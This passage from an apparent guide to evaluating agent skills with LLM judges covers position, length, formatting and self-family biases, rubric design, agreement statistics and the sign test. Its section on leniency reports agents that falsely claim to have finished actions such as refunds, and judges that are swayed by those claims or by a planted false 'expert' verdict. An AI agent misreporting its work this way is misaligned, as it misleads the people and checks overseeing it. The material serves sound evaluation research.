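In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that judges prefer the first output and subtracting a fixed amount. The correction would also differ between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), another study of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position in 794 of the 908 verdicts that changed with the order, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such verdicts and a much weaker preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found large differences among the 21 judge models it tested. The effect can be severe with long outputs. In one collection tested by *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted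 itself on 78.7% of the pairs.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which output is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this explanation. It used texts that teachers had compared for reading difficulty, and found order effects mostly on pairs that were close in the teachers' ranking. Two outputs from the same agent on the same task are often close in quality, so a team testing a skill should expect order effects.

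A small calculation shows how randomization and reversal help. Suppose a skill has no effect, and a judge that must name a winner picks the first output 70% of the time, independently in each session. There are three ways to run the comparison:

- If the skill's output always comes first, the useless skill wins 70% of the comparisons.
- If a random draw decides the order for each task, the skill wins 50% on average.
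- If the judge sees both orders, it picks the skill's output both times with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the baseline's output both times with the same probability. The other 58% of pairs produce contradictory verdicts and count as ties.

Random labels cancel the judge's preference for a position only on average, while reversal cancels it within each task and shows how strong it is. Reversal requires twice as many judge calls but no new agent runs. A consistent verdict does not prove a real difference, since 42% of the pairs in this example produce one by chance. Reversal also cannot correct a preference for length or style, because these stay with the output when its position changes.

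Letting the judge declare a tie can reduce outright reversals without making its verdicts more consistent overall. When Zarei and colleagues added this option, reversals became less common in seven of the eight cases. However, the total share of inconsistent pairs rose in six cases, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet with the article first its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%.

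The most consistent method had the judge analyze the summaries in writing and then compare them on each of four criteria, with ties allowed. Inconsistency was between 11% and 36%, lower than under the simple forced choice in seven of the eight cases. But much of this consistency came from ties. Judges declared a tie in both orders in more than half of the comparisons, and chose the same winner in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human verdicts, so it cannot show whether the tied summaries were equally good.

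### Anthropic's comparator

Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent* contains the full instructions for the comparator in skill-creator, which can test two versions of a skill or a skill against no skill. The judge receives the request, the locations of the two outputs and, optionally, a list of assertions. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It reads both outputs.
2. It works out what the task requires.
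3. It writes a rubric with two parts. Content covers correctness, completeness and accuracy, while structure covers organization, formatting and usability. The judge can adapt these criteria to the task.
4. It scores each output from 1 to 5 on every criterion, averages the scores within each part, averages the two parts, and converts the result to a 10-point scale.
5. It checks any assertions.
6. It chooses the output with the higher rubric score, and uses the assertions only as secondary evidence.

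In Anthropic's sample result, one output scores 4.7 for content and 4.3 for structure. The average is 4.5, which becomes 9.0 out of 10.

Because the judge writes the rubric after reading the outputs, it can include qualities that nobody anticipated. But it may also form a preference and then write criteria that justify it. If the outputs were shown in the reverse order, a new session would write a different rubric, and the team could not tell whether the position or the criteria had changed the verdict. Writing one rubric per task from the request alone and using it in both orders would be safer.

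Equal weighting of content and structure can let a wrong answer win. Suppose one workbook has the correct total and a plain layout, while another has a wrong total and a polished layout:

| Criterion | Plain workbook, correct total | Polished workbook, wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 1 |
| Completeness | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 |
| *Content average* | *5.0* | *3.3* |
| Organization | 3 | 5 |
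| Formatting | 3 | 5 |
| Usability | 3 | 5 |
| *Structure average* | *3.0* | *5.0* |
| **Overall score out of 10** | **8.0** | **8.3** |

The polished workbook wins even though it has the lowest possible score for correctness. It would also fail the assertion about the total, but the rubric score takes priority. The outcome depends on how the judge classifies the error. If the judge also lowered the accuracy score from 4 to 2, the polished workbook would get 7.7 and lose. Elsewhere in the instructions, Anthropic tells the judge to focus on correctness and completeness rather than style, which conflicts with the equal weights.

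Human experts also reward presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the GDPval comparisons and was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. These overall tendencies don't show that the experts preferred incorrect work in any given pair, and presentation is part of the quality of a professional document.

The finance team can avoid the problem by checking its assertions first. A workbook that fails a required assertion loses to one that passes, and the judge compares only pairs in which both pass. Artificial Analysis similarly checks factual requirements one output at a time, then uses separate pairwise comparisons for the quality of the analysis and for presentation.

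Anthropic also tells the judge that ties should be rare, and that if both outputs fail it should pick the one that fails less badly. This is reasonable for an author who has to keep one of two drafts, since picking either of two equally good drafts does little harm, but it is misleading as a measurement. If all ten pairs of workbooks were equally good, a judge that always chose a winner would still pick the skill's workbook about five times and write a reason for each choice. The comparator's instructions also don't include a second comparison in reverse order, so the team would have to add one.

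### Withholding other people's verdicts

A judge should not learn what anyone else thinks of the outputs. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters less when the judge can open the files and check the facts. The judges in the study could read an agent's transcript, run code, query databases and search the web.

The judges had to decide whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers knew the correct answers from the tests included with the five datasets. Each judge assessed about 980 runs three times each, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then had the judge assess the run three more times, with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

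The false sentence made Claude Opus 4.7 abandon 287 of its 747 correct verdicts (38%). GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 28%, Qwen3-235B 24% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 11%. Without the sentence, Opus had been the most accurate of the four. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the run out of deference to the expert. In most of the two Claude models' errors, the judge likewise found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion before reversing it.

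Even a hesitant remark had some effect. When the sentence came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run, the judges abandoned an average of 11% of their correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's claim. (These averages give every combination of judge and dataset equal weight.)

Warning the judge not to defer to earlier reviews helped but did not solve the problem. The warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet abandoned from 18% to 5%, averaged over the datasets, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that Sonnet corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues conclude that judges should learn to weigh earlier opinions instead of ignoring them. However, the added sentence always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong, which would not be true of real reviewers.

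The experiment used pass-or-fail verdicts on single runs, so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons. A label such as "with skill" is also weaker than a confident claim. In a related test, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Still, the team loses nothing by withholding labels, earlier scores and reviewers' comments from the judge. If a colleague has found a real fault in a workbook, the team can record it separately and combine it with the judge's verdict afterward.

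### Comparing the outputs, not the skills

Showing a judge two skill documents and asking which will help more would avoid the expense of running an agent. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, using 151 pairs of skills that models had written from records of earlier runs. They had already measured how much each skill raised or lowered an agent's score on new tasks, and the effects of the two skills in each pair differed by more than 0.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 read both documents in random order and had to choose one. It voted nine times on each pair, and the majority decided.

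The judge picked the more helpful skill in 46.4% of the pairs, which is close to chance. For pairs that differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Nine votes could not correct this, because voting removes random errors but not a consistent preference for the wrong kind of document.

Measurement noise partly explains the overall figure. Each skill's effect was an average over three evaluations, which is often too few to establish a half-point difference. Noise doesn't explain the 15.8%, because random errors would push accuracy toward 50%, not below it. But each skill could appear in up to four pairs, so a few attractive but unhelpful documents may account for much of that result.

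The example Huang and colleagues discuss suggests another explanation. The better of two spreadsheet skills told the agent to calculate values in Python and write the results into the cells, because the benchmark's software might not evaluate formulas. The weaker one gave general advice. Writing fixed values suits that benchmark, but the finance team's workbooks have to update when the figures change. The judge may therefore have missed both what the grader rewarded and what makes a skill useful.

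The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it used a rubric for checking whether a skill explains why agents fail, gives specific steps and forbids risky actions. But Huang and colleagues derived the rubric from pairs in the same data that had large differences and tested it on the same 151 pairs, so the judge's accuracy on new skills is probably lower. Together, this result and the near-zero correlations that Kevin and colleagues found for document ratings are a good reason to compare the finished work.

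### How often experts agree

GDPval is an example of careful blind comparison by human experts. Its public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as accounting, nursing and journalism. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

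The researchers coded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two experts is 1 if they choose the same winner, 0.5 if one chooses a winner and the other a tie, and 0 if they choose opposite winners. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

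A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so only the points above 50 reflect any ability to tell the outputs apart. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50 and the experts 20.8, so the grader is not as close to matching a second expert as its total score makes it seem. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's. Two workbooks by the same agent are harder to tell apart, so the finance team should expect less agreement than these averages.

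The automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' preference for their own output. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access. The researchers still recommend human experts for grading.

Newer and cheaper judges have similar agreement rates. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made blind comparisons between a model's work and a professional's on GDPval tasks. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) about whether the model's work was at least as good. The sample was small and the study used a different measure, so this result doesn't show that the newer judge is better. The study's three LLM judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons.

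### Comparing pairs or scoring one output at a time

An evaluator can also score each output separately and subtract the scores, instead of comparing the outputs directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests the two methods against each other, using one prompt to get a score from 0 to 100 and another to get a choice of A, B or a tie.

Advocates of pairwise comparison argue that picking the better of two outputs is easier than scoring one on a scale. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which pairwise verdicts were more stable and closer to human judgments than separate scores. Critics argue that a judge asked for a winner will pick one even when the difference is trivial.

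Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested pairwise comparison and scoring on 29 pairs of good answers to short questions. Two small, older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a 10-point scale. The average scores of the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4, and the difference was not statistically significant for either judge. In the pairwise comparisons, the judges still chose winners, but 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. For 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority.

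Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate small differences. That is plausible for the pairs with unstable verdicts, but each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 to 10 of the 29 questions. When both answers score above 9 out of 10, the scale has little room to show a difference, so a direct comparison may detect one that the scores miss.

The study also reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini. This is hard to interpret because the paper describes answer A as the one shown first but also says that the order varied at random. If A refers to the answer from a particular model, the 21 majorities could reflect a preference for that model rather than for the first position.

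The two methods can contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which the output with the lower separate score won the direct comparison. It also found cycles, in which a judge preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Cycles can affect a team ranking three or more versions of a skill, but they cannot arise with only two conditions. In Zarei and colleagues' study, at most 1.7% of the usable sets of three contained a cycle once the researchers kept only verdicts that were consistent in both orders.

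Scoring each output separately avoids the effect of output order, but the order of the score options in the rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this effect, treating the choice of a score as a selection from a list. Here too, the remedy is to vary the order of the options and average the scores.

A win in a pairwise comparison doesn't show how large the improvement is or whether either output is good enough to use, so the finance team still needs its assertions.

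### The sign test

Suppose the judge prefers the skill's workbook on eight of the ten tasks and the baseline's on two. The sign test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each side were equally likely to win every comparison. For w wins by the leading side in n decided comparisons,

p = 2 × [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w items from n. The factor of 2 is there because eight wins for the baseline would have been just as surprising. (For an even split, p is 1.) For eight and nine wins in ten,

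8 of 10: p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.11

9 of 10: p = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.02

At the common threshold of 0.05, nine wins in ten decided comparisons are evidence of a preference, but eight are not. Because one verdict can change the conclusion, the team should report the counts along with p. With five decided comparisons, even winning all five gives p = 0.06, which misses the threshold.

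The calculation excludes ties. Eight wins, two losses and ten ties give the same p as eight wins and two losses, but with the ties, the skill's workbook was better on only 40% of the tasks. The report should therefore also include the number of ties.

The test assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the team counted the two orders as separate comparisons, eight wins in ten could become 16 in 20, and p would fall to 0.01 even though the team had tested no more tasks. Each task should contribute one result, however many times the judge compares its outputs.

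The test also assumes that a useless skill would win half the decided comparisons. The judge that picks the first output 70% of the time breaks this assumption if the skill's output always comes first. Over 40 tasks, the useless skill would win about 28 comparisons, which gives a p of about 0.02. Random labels and reversal prevent this error, but they do not stop a judge from preferring longer workbooks. A small p therefore shows that the judge's preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the preferred workbooks are clearer.

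## How LLM judges score work, and how far the scores can be trusted

The finance team could measure how much clearer the skill makes its workbooks by having an LLM judge score each workbook separately, then comparing the average scores with and without the skill. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues popularized LLM judges in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of comparisons. Newer judges are often more accurate, but they still make systematic errors, some of which can make a skill appear to help when it doesn't.

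### What the judge receives and returns

At its simplest, judging takes one call to a language model. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as

verdict = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation and C is the rest of the prompt. For an agent, x can be the finished output, the transcript or both. C normally contains the task and a rubric, and it may include a reference answer or examples of graded work. The verdict can be a yes or no, a number of points, or a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, usually with a written reason.

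*SkillForge* (2026) uses a judge in a system that improves skills for technical support. The judge receives a summary of the customer's case, the conversation so far, a human expert's reply and the agent's reply. It extracts the main action from the expert's reply, ignoring greetings and closing remarks, and decides whether the agent's reply is consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with that action. It returns the verdict with a description of both actions and a short reason, so a person can see what it compared. On a sample labeled by two experts, the judge agreed with their consensus more than 90% of the time.

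With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself. But judges can apply the expected answer too literally. In a compliance test described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent correctly identified a sentence about term and renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a fragment of punctuation.

### One overall score or many yes-or-no questions

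The finance team could ask for a clarity score from 1 to 5, or it could ask ten questions such as "Does every column have a heading?" and count the yes answers. The questions leave less room for interpretation, and the answers show which fault lost a point. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which splitting rating scales into yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini also answered such questions consistently: its answers agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

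LLM judges are much less accurate at rating how good a successful run was than at deciding whether a run succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on recordings of agents using web browsers, phones and desktop computers. The best judges were right about 90% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. The judges also rated how well the agent's actions in successful runs matched the user's intent, and human graders had placed each of these runs at one of two levels. GPT-5.5 did best, but it identified the right level only 58.7% of the time when both levels had equal weight, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges tended to give almost every run the top rating.

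Small questions can also produce misleading scores. If eight of the ten questions concern layout, layout makes up 80% of the score, whether or not the team intended that. Criteria that an output only partly meets are also hard to score. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists and an LLM judge scored 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2 and agreed exactly on 91.8% of them. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1. A team can avoid some of these errors by splitting the item into two questions.

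If a judge scores several criteria, a program should add up the scores. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) asked judges for both criterion scores and an overall score, then tested how well the criterion scores predicted the overall score. They measured the mismatch as √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores explain. The mismatch tended to be much larger than the effect of reformatting the answers. The four judges were small or old models, but adding the scores with a program removes the mismatch for any judge.

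### Judges that read and judges that check

An LLM judge that only reads an agent's description of a workbook cannot check that description against the file on disk. You et al. call a judge that can make such checks an "agent-as-a-judge". It chooses a check, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next check or reach a verdict.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much LLM judges benefit from tools and access to the environment, using 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they restored the environment to the state the agent had left it in, so that the judge could inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted work that was correct with the share of correct work that the judge accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1.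 Tools and access raised F1 by an average of 0.13, but only to 0.72.

The benefit of letting a judge check claims with tools depends on whether the evidence is missing from the prompt. You et al. compared judges on existing sets of answer pairs, and most of the judges that checked claims did worse than strong judges that only read. Many of those verdicts depended on reasoning or preference, so there was less to gain from looking anything up. Checking also costs more, and the judge can check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a tool's result. A judge that can run code may also change the files it is supposed to inspect.

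Programs that can read the relevant state are still usually better graders than LLM judges. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the application's state agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an LLM judge that read the transcript and a selection of screenshots agreed on 95.

### Repeat consistency, accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Repeat consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same input again. Accuracy is how often its verdict matches the correct one, for which evaluators usually use a human label. Accuracy can look high simply because most outputs deserve the same verdict, and Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

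κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose the finance team's agent also writes a note with each workbook, and a judge decides whether the note gives the main reason for a change in costs. A person grades the same 40 notes:

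| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

The judge and the person agree on 28 + 4 = 32 notes, so pₒ = 0.80. The person passes 75% of the notes and the judge 85%, so

pₑ = 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675

κ = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.38

A judge that passed every note would have an accuracy of 75% and a κ of 0, so this judge's 80% accuracy is only a small improvement. The table also shows that it rejects only 7% of the good notes but accepts 60% of the bad ones. If these rates were the same in both conditions, the measured lift would be only a third of the true lift, by the formula for grading errors given with the assertions.

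κ depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the judge. If 20 notes were good and 20 bad, and the judge made four errors of each kind, its accuracy would still be 80% but κ would be 0.60. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no rubric items, for a κ of 0.76. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that had notes on each task's subgoals, but the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure.

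For scores from 1 to 5, evaluators often use a weighted κ that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. *FinTrace* (2026) found weighted κ between 0.63 and 0.86 for a judge of financial agents. On the quality of the final answer, agreement was 0.72 between the judge and the human consensus, and 0.57 among the people themselves. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, because the two figures come from different statistics and a consensus averages out individual quirks.

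*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses rank correlations, which test only whether a judge puts outputs in the same order as people do. A judge that scores every output one point higher than people do still has a perfect rank correlation. The extra point doesn't affect measured lift, but it can make a workbook seem good enough to send when it isn't.

### Results from 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences about open-ended answers, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows six of the judges. A repeat consistency of 1 means the judge gave identical verdicts in every run, and position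 bias is how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench (%) | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | Repeat consistency, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 8.3 |
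| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 19.2 |

Of the judges tested for repeat consistency, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, but it also had the largest position bias and one of the lowest κ values on JudgeBench. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Repeated runs therefore measure how much a judge's verdicts vary, not whether they are right.

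The judges score almost equally well on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench, where Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth place to twentieth. The benchmarks test different skills, since a judge can prefer the same answers people do and still miss a calculation error. A team cannot assume that a judge with a high score on either benchmark will be reliable on the team's own workbooks.

Across the 21 judges, κ on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points below the percentage agreement. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, accounts for only part of it. If chance agreement were one third, as the paper assumes for three possible verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78, not 0.48. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which judges and people often call differently, because κ includes the pairs that people called a tie and the agreement figures leave them out. The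 study also switched off or limited the models' reasoning where it could, so judges that reason at length may do better.

### What changes when the judge is replaced

A team that reruns its evaluation every few months will eventually have to change judges, because providers retire old models. If the score then changes, the new judge may be more accurate or just biased differently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, tested on four sets of human-labeled answers.

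Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size was the only upgrade that brought a statistically reliable gain, and it did so on only two of the four test sets. On LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair is written to look attractive, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. When two other judges were included, no single model was best on every set. The sets had between 200 and 1,997 usable examples, so the audit could have missed small improvements.

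The software around the judge can also change the score. In a separate experiment, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and one pair's accuracy rose by 32 points. When the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not count how often this happened. Part of the gain may therefore come from the program reading more of the later verdicts. A team should store the judge's full responses and count the unreadable ones. When it changes judges, it should also regrade the stored outputs from both conditions, as it would after correcting a faulty assertion.

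### When a panel helps

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three LLM judges are each right 80% of the time and all make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time, so the team pays three times as much for no gain in accuracy.

An LLM judge tends to repeat its errors when asked the same question several times. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated votes, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. When used to predict the accuracy of panels of these votes on LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for one that included the correlation.

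Panels of different models also improved accuracy less than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. In Sun and colleagues' study, a vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the whole pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

A panel of LLM judges can still be useful when the judges have opposite biases, such as each favoring outputs from its own model family. A team can easily check whether a second judge would help by having both judges score the same sample of human-labeled outputs. If both are wrong on the same outputs, adding the second judge will not help.

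### Preference for length and formatting

Longer answers usually contain more information, so length is a reasonable sign of quality unless the extra words add nothing. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for length on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik found a strong preference in some of the same models, using 50 pairs in which one answer was expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The right-hand column below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

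| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict, ordinary pairs | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since both studies tested these five models, the difference in results probably comes from how the studies were designed. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and a clear difference in quality will usually decide the verdict. A correlation over all pairs also mixes the judge's preference for length with any real tendency of longer answers to be better or worse, and these two effects can cancel out. Soumik's pairs hold the content roughly constant, so little besides length can affect the verdict. With 50 pairs, though, the two negative scores could be due to chance, and an expanded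 answer may sometimes be clearer.

The controlled result is more relevant to the finance team, because two workbooks by the same agent are often close in quality. Zarei and colleagues' summaries, where the longer one usually won, were probably also close in quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a measure of length bias that works on ordinary outputs if people have labeled them. It is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right on 90% of the first kind of pair and 60% of the second has a length bias of 30 points.

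Formatting had an even larger effect. When Soumik presented the same content both as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores of +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, had a score of +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

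The most successful remedy Soumik tested had the judge reason step by step, score five criteria and repeat the comparison in the opposite order. This raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller, uncertain gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a judge that agrees more with people on ordinary answers may still favour length or formatting. A more direct remedy is to convert both outputs to the same format before judging, unless formatting is part of what the skill should improve.

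### Preference for the judge's own model family

If a Qwen judge often picks answers by Qwen, it may be biased, or the answers may be good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. Four families of older open models judged one another's answers to 194 prompts. When a model judged answers from its own family, they came from a smaller or larger model, never from itself.

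The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a family preference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, which is also a preference of 7.6 points. A simpler calculation, which compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats other families, would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased. Across the four families, the average preference was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

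The judges probably prefer text from related models because it is more familiar. They could predict that text more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove the cause, but two other studies are consistent with it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models showed no preference for their own work when they judged lists of choices, which carried no writing style. The preference returned when the researchers labeled a list as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true.

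Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no clear preference in any of three families. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether judges were more likely to accept failed runs by their own family. Qwen2.5-VL was stricter with its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear tendency across six ways of judging.

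The bias therefore appears in some settings but is usually only a few points, which matters most when outputs are close in quality. To reduce it, a team can use a judge from another model family or balance the families on its panel. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

### Leniency toward confident but wrong work

LLM judges accept failed agent runs more often than they reject successful ones. Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 runs, and people labeled 43% of them as successes. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Across 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The set contained more failures than successes, but that explains only a small part of the imbalance. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted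 99.8% of the successes but rejected only 46.3% of the failures.

This seems to be because judges rely on the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the choice of screenshots changed only 5 to 7%, about as many as rerunning the judge with some randomness (6 to 9%). The text also contains useful evidence, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it. But it misleads the judge when an agent ends a failed run by claiming success. On 284 especially hard runs, many of which ended this way, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, no better than marking every run as a failure.

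Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, where a database shows what the agent really did. In 36% of the failed runs, the agent falsely claimed to have completed an action such as a refund. Five judges, each with several prompts, had to tell these runs from real successes. The best result was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Confident phrases such as "successfully updated" raised a judge's estimate of task completion by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded.

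Neither removing the agent's final message nor adding a checklist or the full task specification solved the problem. A simple program that counts words and phrases did much better, scoring 0.83 on new tasks. However, Advani trained it on labeled runs from the same benchmark and defined false claims by the wording of the final message, so it might do worse elsewhere. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were also weaker than current ones.

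LLM judges can be lenient on code for a similar reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that they reward clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments while missing faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human reviewer gave 2.

Telling a judge to be stricter can make it reject successful work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a judge that accepted 26.1% of failed attempts to pick up and place a can. Better instructions reduced this to zero on the same recordings, but the judge then recognized only 68.8% of the successes. It is safer to give the judge evidence that does not depend on the agent's account, such as the saved workbook or the database.

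### Sensitivity to the wording of the rubric

If a rubric requires workbooks to be "clear", the judge has to decide what clear means, and a small difference in wording can change that decision. The instructions around the rubric matter too. *Rubricon* gave four judges the same criteria with two sets of instructions, and the judges generally agreed better with human experts under one set than under the other.

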